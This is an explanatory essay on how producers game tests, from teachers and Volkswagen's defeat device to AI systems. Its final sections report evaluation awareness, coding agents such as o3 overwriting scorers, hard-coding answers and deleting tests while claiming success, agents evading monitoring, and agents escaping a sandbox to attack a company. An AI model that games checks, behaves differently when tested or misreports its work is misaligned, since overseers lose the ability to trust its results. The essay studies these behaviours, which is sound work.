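Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, use Baker's example of a school system that gives standardized tests but does not pay teachers by the results. Paying by results would give teachers a reason to teach to the test. Kaarbøe and Olsen add that teachers may do so even without such pay, since good scores can make them look talented and lead to a raise or a better class later. Similarly, a programmer on a flat fee may work toward passing the tests in the hope of a recommendation.

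### Two tests in Texas

In the 1990s, Texas gave its pupils a yearly state test, the TAAS. Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils, which has no consequences for pupils or school staff.

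Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth graders' reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color, about as much as in the rest of the country. A gain of 0.4 would lift an average pupil above about 66% of 1994's pupils, and a gain of 0.14 above about 56%. The exception was fourth-grade mathematics, where Texas clearly outpaced the nation, with NAEP gains of 0.25 to 0.43, though the gains on the state test were larger still. The gap between black and white pupils was narrowing quickly on the state test, and by 1998 it was about half as wide as on NAEP, where it had grown slightly.

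Klein and colleagues did not know why gains were larger on the Texas state test than on NAEP, but they suspected narrow preparation. Texas published the questions after every exam, and the next year's exam closely resembled them in question types, terms and graphics. Some schools hired outside contractors to coach teachers or pupils. The two tests may also cover somewhat different material. Pupils may try less hard on NAEP, but that could explain a difference in gains only if their effort changed from year to year. Some pupils were also close to the top score on the state test, which would have made its gains look smaller.

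Another team at RAND, the research organization where Klein worked, had recently praised Texas for its NAEP results. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* notes that the critical paper appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election and seemed to contradict the earlier one. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier one compared states after adjusting for differences in their pupils. Texas schools may well have been better than most and still have improved much less than the state test suggested.

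A smaller study had first made Klein and colleagues suspicious. About 2,000 fifth graders at 20 Texas schools took the state test and, a few weeks later, three other tests. The table shows how closely some of the results agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Tests compared | Across pupils | Across school averages |
|---|---|---|
| Outside mathematics test and outside science test | 0.55 | 0.78 |
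| State mathematics test and outside mathematics test | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| State mathematics test and state reading test | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Averages are usually more reliable than single scores, so two tests normally agree more closely when researchers compare schools instead of pupils. Here, pupils who did well on the state test tended to do well on the outside mathematics test, but schools with high state averages did no better on the outside test than other schools. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if some schools coached much harder than others. With only 20 schools, though, the true correlation between school averages could plausibly be as high as 0.4, and Klein and colleagues warned against applying the result to the whole state.

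Evidence from other states is similar. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) cites an estimate by the testing researcher Daniel Koretz that scores in Kentucky rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that decided teachers' rewards, and by much less on a separate test. It also cites a study by the economist Brian Jacob of a Chicago policy that held back low-scoring pupils and put their schools on probation. Scores rose, mostly in the skills that the high-stakes exam covered, and some schools raised them further by moving more pupils into special education. In Virginia, some school districts served higher-calorie lunches on test days.

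Klein and colleagues recommended that states occasionally check their gains with an outside test. Koretz has proposed a cheaper version, which adds a few audit items to the state test. These questions cover the same material in a form that teachers haven't seen. If pupils improve on the familiar questions but not on the audit items, the gain probably comes from coaching.

### Prizes for Kenyan teachers

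A lottery decided which schools took part in the program that Glewwe and colleagues studied, so they could show what would have happened without the rewards. Comparisons between tests can't show this. In 1998 a Dutch aid organization, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers at 50 of 100 struggling primary schools in western Kenya. The prizes ranged from bed linen and a blanket worth about $26 to a suit worth about $51, or 21% to 43% of a typical teacher's monthly salary. A school's chances of winning depended on the average result of all its pupils in grades 4 to 8 on the government's district exams. To stop schools from pushing weak pupils out, the organization gave anyone who skipped the exams zero in English and 15 out of 100 in six other subjects, less than a pupil could expect from guessing.

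By the second year, the prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the prize formula. About two thirds of that lead came from more pupils taking the exam. The exam cost a family about $2, and some didn't pay. The formula counted an absent pupil as about 13 marks on average, while those who took the exam averaged 38, so each extra pupil a teacher persuaded to take it added about 25 marks, even if the pupil had learned nothing. Participation rose by 7 percentage points. The dropout rate, which the organization had hoped to reduce, did not change.

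The other third came from higher exam scores, which rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. International Child Support also gave pupils its own exam, which carried no prizes, and the second-year gain on it was about zero. In the first year, both exams were multiple-choice, and the prize schools made similar small gains on each. In the second year, most questions on the organization's exam were fill-in-the-blank. Pupils at the prize schools did better on its few hard multiple-choice questions than their other answers would suggest, apparently because they had learned to guess instead of leaving questions blank.

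Glewwe and colleagues also sent observers to the schools. Before the program, teachers were absent about a fifth of the time, and the prizes didn't change their attendance or how they taught. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the program, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils at the other schools. Extra exam practice sessions did become more common.

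The experiment is good evidence that the gains were narrow, but it doesn't show that teachers gave up better teaching to get them. None of the broader measures got worse. The practice sessions took place in the evenings, at weekends and in vacations, so teachers seem to have added them to a fairly light workload. The estimates are also imprecise, so the difference between the gains on the two exams could be due to chance, and so could the fading of the exam gains after the prizes stopped.

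### Teachers who changed the answers

A teacher can also raise scores without teaching or drill. In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a ninth-grade teacher giving pupils the answers to a statewide test. In Baker's terms, this activity has no true value and an enormous effect on the measure, and little but the risk of getting caught deters it.

Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated how often teachers cheated on tests in Chicago schools. They used every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a yearly standardized test from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classrooms where scores jumped sharply one year, then rose very little or fell the next, and where the answers also had odd patterns. For example, many pupils gave the same string of answers, or one pupil got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

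An honest classroom can have a suspicious jump in scores or suspicious answers by chance, but it should rarely have both. Suppose that, without any cheating, 5% of 1,000 classrooms would have a suspicious jump and 5% would have suspicious answers. If the two are unrelated, two or three classrooms should have both. If 40 do, then about 37 of them probably involve cheating. Jacob and Levitt did a more careful version of this calculation, using ordinary classrooms to estimate how often the two occur together without cheating. They found serious cheating in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms, or about 200 a year. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary of this paper and a companion study, gives a range of 3% to 5%.

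The real figure is probably higher, because the method detects only altered answer sheets and misses other cheating, such as teachers allowing extra time. It also missed many of the moderate cases when Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering some answers themselves. The suspicious answers did not cluster by topic, which suggests that the method was not mistaking honest drill for cheating, as it might have if a class had practiced only fractions.

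In 1996 Chicago began putting schools with low reading scores on probation and holding back pupils who missed a minimum score. Cheating then rose sharply in classrooms with many low-achieving pupils but did not rise in those with average or better pupils. It was rarer in classes that took two different exams at once, where it would have been harder to do, and in classes with many pupils whose scores didn't count, where it would have been less useful.

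### Bonuses that worked in India

The strongest contrary evidence comes from the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) describes an experiment in 300 rural government primary schools. In 100 of them, teachers could earn a bonus based on the whole school's improvement, and in another 100 the bonus was based on the improvement of each teacher's own pupils. The remaining 100 offered no bonus. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's salary.

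After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead in science and social studies, where teachers could earn no bonus. If teachers had been moving effort away from these subjects, scores in them should have fallen. Pupils gained on questions testing both "conceptual" and "mechanical" skills. Both weak and strong pupils improved, and the bonuses raised scores more than spending a somewhat larger sum on extra teachers and materials.

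In the second year, individual bonuses raised test scores by 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for whole-school bonuses. Muralidharan (2011), in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, followed the schools for longer and found that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses scored 0.54 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.35 higher in language than pupils in schools without bonuses.

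Muralidharan and Sundararaman had used Baker's model to explain why this might happen. When teachers do little to begin with, the benefit of getting them to do more can easily outweigh the harm from some distortion in what they do. On a typical day in India, a quarter of primary teachers were absent and less than half were teaching. As in Kenya, the bonuses did not make teachers turn up more often, but the Indian teachers who did turn up taught more. This argument is weaker where teachers already work hard, and two experiments with performance pay in New York and Tennessee found no effect on learning.

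Exam practice may also be close to ordinary good teaching in India, where exams are so central to schooling. Practice can be useful in itself. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite research in which frequent testing helped people remember even material that the tests hadn't covered. In the drill example, suppose an hour of drill teaches 80% as much as an hour of ordinary teaching, so that *f* becomes (1, 0.8) while *g* remains (0.2, 1). The attainable share rises from 4% to 59%, although the test is the same.

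Glewwe and colleagues were not fully convinced that the Indian gains reflected learning, because some of the unfamiliar questions were multiple-choice. Part of the gain could therefore have come from test technique, as it apparently did in Kenya. Test technique seems unlikely to explain a lead of half a standard deviation after five years, but it could account for some of the gains in the unrewarded subjects.

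### What makes a test worth teaching to

People who defend teaching to the test usually have a good test in mind, one on which the easiest way to a higher score is to learn the subject. Baker's formula supports them. In the earlier example, where drill teaches nothing, if a redesigned test cuts drill's effect on the score from 1 to 0.1, so that *g* = (0.2, 0.1), the attainable share rises from 4% to 80%. Real teaching raises the score no more than it did on the old test, so the improvement comes entirely from reducing the effect of drill.

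The designers of the Texas state test also meant it to measure problem-solving and higher-order thinking, but its predictability from year to year seems to have let teachers prepare for it narrowly. The Kenyan exams were almost entirely multiple-choice and closely modeled on the national leaving exam, so pupils could practice guessing. The Indian tests asked about concepts as well as routine skills, and some questions came in an unfamiliar form, so there was less to gain from rehearsing one kind of question. How much to tell producers about a test beforehand is a separate decision.

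The scoring rule mattered too. In Kenya, a school could improve its result by getting more pupils to take the exam. The Indian program rewarded improvement at every level of achievement, so a teacher couldn't do well by concentrating on pupils just below a pass mark. Its designers had intended to avoid such side effects. In Texas and Chicago, by contrast, a single cutoff decided whether a pupil graduated or moved up a grade.

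None of these studies compared different tests under the same bonus, so the evidence that test design matters comes mainly from comparing places that also differ in other ways. Indian teachers, for example, could earn individual bonuses, while Kenyan teachers could win only as a school. The best evidence from a single place is that Kenyan pupils did better on multiple-choice questions, but it comes from only four questions in one English exam.

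### What a parent could have known

After two years, pupils in Kenya and Andhra Pradesh whose teachers could earn rewards were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the rewarded results. The Indian pupils had also learned more in subjects that carried no reward, while much of the Kenyan lead came from which pupils showed up on exam day. Parents could not have seen this difference from the 0.22 figure alone. A Kenyan parent could have discovered the change in exam attendance by asking how many pupils took the exam that year and the year before, which requires no knowledge of teaching.

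In Texas, a child's score on the state test still indicated fairly well how that child would do on other tests. But a parent choosing a school by its average score would have learned almost nothing, at least among the 20 schools that Klein and colleagues examined. The state's scores also rose much more each year than children's knowledge did.

Some parents may not mind their child learning to guess well on Kenya's leaving exam, because it decides which secondary school the child can attend, if any. Glewwe and colleagues point out that the child benefits at the expense of another who wanted the same place.

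In the Chicago classrooms where Jacob and Levitt suspected cheating, pupils made large gains on one year's test and lost most of them by the next. Pupils in classrooms with large gains but normal-looking answers kept most of theirs. A parent could have seen this difference by waiting a year, but by then the child had usually moved on to another teacher.

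## Producers that behave differently while being tested

Suppose the bookkeeper's invoicing program gets tax rates from an online service that charges for every look-up, and the programmer has agreed to pay. The programmer could make the program use the service for orders dated last year and guess the rate for newer ones. The program would then calculate all ten totals correctly. If the bookkeeper suspected that those totals were stored and tried ten other old orders, the new totals would also be correct, but the program would start making mistakes with the first new order.

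Her check is accurate in this case. The program does good work only while the check lasts, because something (here, the date) distinguishes the check from ordinary use. Repeating the check would only make her more confident that the program does good work in ordinary use, which is false.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Carmakers in the United States have to show in a laboratory test that a new model meets pollution limits. The car's wheels turn on rollers, so the driver doesn't need to steer. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds while instruments analyze the exhaust.

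Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected when their emissions were being tested. It used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the regulators' violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software turned the emissions controls fully on when these matched the test and turned them down in normal driving. With the controls turned down, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog, at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. US law prohibits such software as a "defeat device".

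The laboratory measurements were correct, since the emissions controls worked and each car was clean during its test. But running such controls fully all the time can use more fuel and wear out parts sooner, so Volkswagen could benefit from running them fully only during tests.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found that two diesel Volkswagens exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides on ordinary roads, although both had met it in a California laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, had commissioned the study, which measured road emissions with portable instruments. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car tested, a diesel BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road conditions alone couldn't explain the Volkswagens' emissions.

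Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software. California's regulators tested the cars again and found little improvement. The company did not admit what it had done until September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. By then the defeat-device software was in nearly half a million American cars, Yacobucci (2015) reported for Congress in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*. The affected cars went back to the 2009 model year, according to the California Air Resources Board's announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

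An owner could not have noticed any of this, since neither the dashboard nor the fuel pump shows nitrogen oxide emissions. But the difference was so large that testing two cars with the right instruments was enough to raise the alarm.

### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

A manufacturer that knows the test conditions in advance can design a car to do better in the test than on the road, even if the car can't recognize the test. Europe's figures for fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO₂), which rise and fall together, seem to show this happening on a large scale.

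The European Union adopted CO₂ limits for new cars in 2009. The limits apply to the average laboratory emissions of all the cars a manufacturer sells. Cars registered in 2001 emitted about 4% more on the road than in the official test, and by 2016 the gap had grown to about 37% (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*). An earlier report with the same title (ICCT, 2024) found that official emissions of combustion and hybrid cars fell by 19.5% between those built in 2009 and those built in 2022, but emissions on the road fell by only 5.8%.

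A constant gap would do less harm, because buyers could learn to add a fifth to the official figure and regulators could set stricter limits to allow for it. A growing gap makes old corrections wrong and can make cars seem to improve when they haven't. The growth also suggests that manufacturers were adapting to the test, although we can't tell from these figures how much of it came from changes in how people drive.

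In September 2017 the EU began to replace the old laboratory cycle with a more realistic one, the WLTP. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported that ICCT researchers expected it to cut the gap roughly in half. Peter Mock of the ICCT warned that the new procedure also had loopholes that could let the gap grow again. In Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, Mock called for road tests of fuel use and a legal limit on the gap, of the kind Europe already had for air pollutants.

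The new cycle did better than expected at first. In drivers' fuel records, the gap was about 8% for cars registered in 2018. It then began to widen, as Mock had warned. Earlier ICCT studies found a gap of 14% by 2022. Díaz and colleagues used records from the same website but found a gap of 11% to 12% for 2021 to 2023, still rising. Fuel-card data published by the Government of the Netherlands (2025) also show the gap for petrol and diesel cars growing again from 2022.

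The drivers' records come from volunteers on the German website Spritmonitor. The carmakers' association ACEA objected that such data were not fully representative. It said the only official source was the fuel monitors the EU had required in new cars since 2021, which had not yet collected enough data to show a trend (e-mc2.gr, *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*). These monitors record how much fuel a car has used and how far it has gone. Garages read them during repairs, and since 2023 inspectors have read them too, if the owner agrees.

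Data from the monitors have since shown a larger gap. In the first release, which covered 617,000 cars, petrol cars were 23.7% and diesel cars 18.1% above their official figures, according to InsideEVs. Díaz and colleagues analyzed about 8 million cars and found an average gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. ACEA was probably right that the volunteers were unrepresentative, but the volunteers' records understated the gap.

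Official emissions of all new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by 15%. Most of the drop on the road came from people buying electric cars. Among cars with an engine, official emissions fell by 16% and emissions on the road fell by 1%.

### Plug-in hybrids

The gap is far wider for plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that owners can charge from the mains. Their official figure depends on the assumed share of distance driven on electricity. Suppose a car emits 140 grams of CO₂ per kilometer on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the assumed share is 80%, the official figure is 28 grams. If drivers actually use the battery for only 10% of the distance, the car emits 126 grams per kilometer on average.

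Díaz and colleagues calculated these gaps from the on-board monitors:

| Year of registration | Combustion cars and ordinary hybrids | Plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

A gap of 401% means that the average plug-in hybrid emitted about five times its official figure. The European Environment Agency (EEA, 2026) published the next year's data on September 3, 2026. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 145 grams on the road, about six times the 24 grams measured in the official test, according to *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* by Transport & Environment (T&E). T&E campaigns for stricter rules, but its figures come from the agency's data on 220,000 cars. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* gives the previous year's averages as 138 and 28 grams, so the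 official figure fell while emissions on the road rose.

The cars don't detect that they are being tested, and drivers decide whether to plug in. But the formula assumes that cars with a longer electric range are driven more on electricity, so a manufacturer can lower the official figure by fitting a bigger battery, even if nobody charges it.

The EU adjusted the formula in 2025 to make it more realistic and plans another correction in 2027. The Dutch government expects the new method to narrow the gap. Carmakers want the 2027 correction cancelled, and a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future ones, according to newmobility.news (2026). Some producers may already depend on a fault in a check by the time monitoring exposes it, and may resist attempts to fix it.

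### Why one car tells its owner so little

Drivers can measure their cars' fuel use, whereas the Volkswagen owners couldn't measure their cars' emissions. But if a car uses 19% more fuel than advertised, cold winters, short trips or hard acceleration may be part of the reason, and the driver can't tell how much of the difference comes from the test.

Averaging over many cars can separate the official test's effect on the gap from differences between drivers. Suppose drivers' individual gaps typically vary by 15 percentage points around the average. One car then provides almost no evidence about the official test, but the average of 10,000 randomly chosen cars has a typical error of about 0.15 points, small enough to detect a rise from 18% to 19%. More records would not have fixed the Spritmonitor figures, however, because people who log their fuel differ from other drivers.

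Collecting these data doesn't stop manufacturers from designing for the laboratory, since the limits still depend on laboratory results. The European Commission acknowledges that the limits are effective only to the extent that official values represent real-world emissions. EU law requires it to assess a correction that could apply from 2030. The correction would tighten a manufacturer's CO₂ target to offset any growth in the gap between its official and real-world emissions, so the manufacturer would gain little from improvements that exist only in the laboratory. Díaz and colleagues think it could start as early as 2027.

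### AI systems that recognize a test

Developers test AI models in artificial situations before releasing them, and a model may detect signs that a situation is artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. At Volkswagen, people wrote the software that detected the test, but an AI model can acquire this ability without anyone intending it. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, suspects that one model acquired it through training meant to improve the model's capabilities.

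Recent models often recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document Anthropic published with the model. In 43% of transcripts from automated safety tests, the model was judged to have treated the situation as a test and to have let this shape a concrete choice. The rates for three earlier Claude models were 32% to 36%. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed the transcripts, and an AI judge scored each one from 1 to 10. Transcripts that scored at least 6 counted toward the rate.

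cheema objects that the system card doesn't give the direction or size of the effect on the model's behavior. A model that behaves a little more cautiously in 43% of tests is much less worrying than one that hides serious misconduct in them. cheema also finds the card's wording unclear enough to leave the 43% itself in doubt.

Chinese models can also recognize tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. The 60% and Anthropic's 43% come from different measures, so they don't show that Kimi recognizes tests more often than Claude.

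In work described in the FAR.AI talk, researchers edited models' written reasoning to change what the models believed about being tested. The models acted covertly more often when the researchers removed passages about being tested, and less often when they inserted such passages. The effect was only partial, and the speaker did not fully know why.

In November 2026, peralice tried a simpler change on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The task was a honeypot, a situation designed to tempt a model into cheating, and Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice told the model in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

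peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, "very tentative". Because such runs are expensive, it covers a single scenario and a single added line, the one that had looked most telling in earlier tests. After a comment by another user, Tim Hua, peralice dropped the original title, which had called the model "Very, Very Paranoid", and wrote that this might not be true. On a separate task with exploitable flaws that was not a honeypot, Fable 5.2 did cheat. peralice concluded that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as often as Claude Opus 5.5, although it cheated only about a third as often on peralice's benchmark as a whole.

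The added line mentioned agent behavior, so it may have hinted at the test's purpose as well as revealing that there was a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where the models met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance. Naming the test's true objective shifted performance substantially in one direction, and naming a false objective shifted it substantially in the other.

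All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, the reverse of what happened at Volkswagen. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A model that thinks a test is about persistence, for example, might continue despite a warning it would otherwise obey. So a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model does worse in real use than in tests.

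Even when the direction is known, a falling rate of bad behavior is hard to interpret. Let *q* be the share of tests a model recognizes, *r*T its rate of cheating when it recognizes a test, and *r*U its rate otherwise. The measured rate is

*q* × *r*T + (1 − *q*) × *r*U.

Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognizes a test (*r*T) and 34% of the time when it doesn't (*r*U). The developer would measure a cheating rate of 34% if the model recognizes none of the tests, 20.5% if it recognizes half, and 9.7% if it recognizes nine in ten. In all three cases, the model would cheat equally often in real use. A newer model with a lower measured rate may be more honest, or it may only be better at recognizing tests.

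### Testing under real conditions

The bookkeeper could make her check look more like ordinary work by putting this month's date on the old orders. The program would then start guessing tax rates, and she would see the errors. But she would have to realize that the date could be a clue, and a program could use other clues, such as the number of orders arriving together. Designers of realistic tests for AI models have the same difficulty, and a more capable model may detect clues they have missed.

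She could also measure the program in use by running every new order through it for a month while a clerk prepares the invoices as before, then comparing the two. This takes a lot more work than checking ten old totals, and the program could still change its behavior after the month is over. The on-board monitors in European cars avoid that problem because they record fuel use for the car's whole life.

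*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) applied this approach to 8,600 sessions of real work by AI coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't convert. The sessions came from a public collection and from the researchers' own organization, Transluce, so other users' rates may differ. Studies like this also find problems only after people have started relying on the work, and in Volkswagen's case that took about six years.

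## How AI coding agents pass tests without doing the work

Software teams relied on checks like the bookkeeper's long before AI systems wrote code. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of another program on a fixed input and compares the result with the answer the test's author expects. For the invoicing program, a unit test might enter an order for three chairs at 40 euros each with a 10% discount, and fail unless the total is 108 euros. A large project can have thousands of tests, and a computer can often run them all in minutes after each change. Many teams accept a change only if every test passes.

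A unit test covers only the case its author thought of. This did limited harm when the people writing the code also wanted it to work.

### Repair by deletion

Automated tools were changing code to pass tests before language models could write useful code. GenProg, a program from around 2010, tried to repair faulty software by deleting, copying or swapping pieces of code until it found a version that passed all the tests. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs. In 2015 Zichao Qi and colleagues examined those repairs and found correct ones for only 2 of the 55 bugs. Most of the rest amounted to removing the part of the program that misbehaved, which sometimes also removed useful features or opened security holes. Some of the tests didn't check the program's output, only whether it finished without reporting an error. Qi and colleagues then built a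 repair program that could only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct repairs as GenProg.

Nobody had designed GenProg to cheat. Deletions are easy to find by random search, and the tests accepted them.

### Tests as a training reward

Coding agents are language models that can read files, run commands and edit code. Developers improve them with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. Every attempt needs a score, and people can't read that much code, but a computer can run tests on it. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that developers usually build training tasks from real software projects and reward the model when its code passes a set of tests. For example, they can take a project's code from before someone fixed a bug, ask the model to fix the bug, and check the result with the tests that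 came with the real fix.

An agent therefore faces unit tests twice, first in training and again when a customer uses them to decide whether to accept its work. If a shortcut passes the tests during training, the agent will use it more often, and the shortcut may then pass the customer's tests too. The bookkeeper's programmer would have to think of storing the ten totals, whereas an agent may already have been rewarded for similar tricks on thousands of earlier tasks.

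### What gaming a test looks like

The table sorts the behaviors by what the agent does, with the equivalent for the invoicing program.

| What the agent does | What the bookkeeper's programmer would do | Would ten other old invoices expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizes the expected answers | Store the ten totals in the program | Yes |
| Writes a narrow solution | Handle only the discount rates in the ten orders | Only if they include another rate |
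| Alters the test | Change the spreadsheet that compares totals so that it always shows a match | Not if she uses the same spreadsheet |
| Finds the answer instead of deriving it | Have the program look up each total in the firm's files | Not if those totals are in the files too |

Programmers call the first behavior hard-coding. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists it among the ways current agents often cheat.

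Narrow solutions are harder to classify, because an honest programmer can also write one by forgetting a case, such as reduced tax rates. When asked for a faster program, peralice found, Claude Fable 5.2 tuned its code to the test cases and did an unusual amount of the work outside the part that the test measured. Some of this might look like clever engineering.

An agent that alters the test is more clearly cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives examples from OpenAI's model o3. In one, o3 changed what "equal" meant so that the scoring program would treat any answer as equal to the right one. In another, it replaced the scoring program with one that always reported success.

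METR also caught o3 copying an answer when the task was to write a fast version of a calculation. The scoring system had already computed the correct result for comparison, so o3's program searched the computer's memory for that result and returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

In the most extreme case known so far, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the offline system meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

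An agent that copies the real fix from a later version of the project hands in good code, but passing the test this way doesn't show how it would handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet. In the o3 case, the code itself was worthless, because outside the test there was no correct result in memory to return.

### What METR found in o3

When METR ran o3 on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, the model gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering, it did so in roughly 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often, and in every run of one task. METR suggests that o3 gamed RE-Bench more because it could see the whole scoring program there, which made the program easier to bypass and may also have given the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software connecting the model to its tools was different.

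o3 didn't misunderstand what people wanted. After it had produced the plan to look up the calculation's result, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also tried adding instructions to another task, with 20 runs for each version. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, it did so in 14 of the 20.

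People who tried METR's tasks earned more money for better scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. People have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally saw that too.

These rates are probably too low. METR looked for gaming by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another AI model read the transcripts, then reviewed the suspicious runs by hand. On one set of runs from an older model, the first method found three cases and the second found four, but both methods found two of the same cases. If the methods missed cases independently, the likely total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five METR found. The true number could be higher, because both methods are better at catching blatant cases.

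What counts as gaming is also partly a matter of judgment. On one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from the computer, although they weren't stored there. METR still counted those runs as gaming. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of these problems by planting loopholes in a set of coding tasks, so that a program can automatically detect when an agent uses one. The count is reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may also find others.

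### What reinforcement learning adds

METR suspected that training had taught o3 to cheat, but it had no version of the model without that training for comparison. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner made such a comparison in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). They built eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a model had to summarize a set of articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of the missing article.

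Two of the situations used programming problems in which one of the unit tests expected a wrong answer. A correct program fails that test, so a program can pass them all only by producing the wrong answer there. The model had three attempts, could see the outputs each test expected, and could decline to submit anything. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark from about the same time, uses a similar idea.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran these tests on four pairs of models with public weights. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first, partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In all four pairs, the second model gamed its task more often, by 32% to 170%. Averaged over the models, the rate of gaming rose by 43% in situations without coding and roughly quadrupled (a 301% increase) in those with coding. The training had consisted largely of mathematics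 and coding problems, so one would expect learned shortcuts to show up most in coding.

Part of the increase comes from ability, because some of the earlier models got stuck in the more complicated situations before they could cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell whether the later models thought more about how to get a high score or only wrote more of that thinking down. The sample is only four pairs of models, all since replaced by newer ones, but the increase appeared in every pair.

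Giving a model more time to reason also raised the rate of gaming slightly, although the effect varied between situations. Letting the model give up reduced gaming substantially, as did telling it not to exploit a particular feature of the task, but neither ended it. The second result seems to conflict with METR's finding that instructions hardly helped. The difference may be that METR's instructions were general, while these named the loophole. If so, instructions are of limited use to the bookkeeper, who doesn't know enough about programming to name one. Efroni has begun to test whether instructions can also prevent exploits their writer didn't anticipate.

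### When honest work doesn't pass

An agent that has seen a public benchmark during training might cheat on it only because it remembers how. Gui tested this with new problems, in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still tried to obtain the answer. The models began by searching the project's history for the real fix. Some then inspected the version-control system's database of old files and searched the whole computer for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests. The models did this mostly on the hardest problems, and differed in how often they tried and how far they went.

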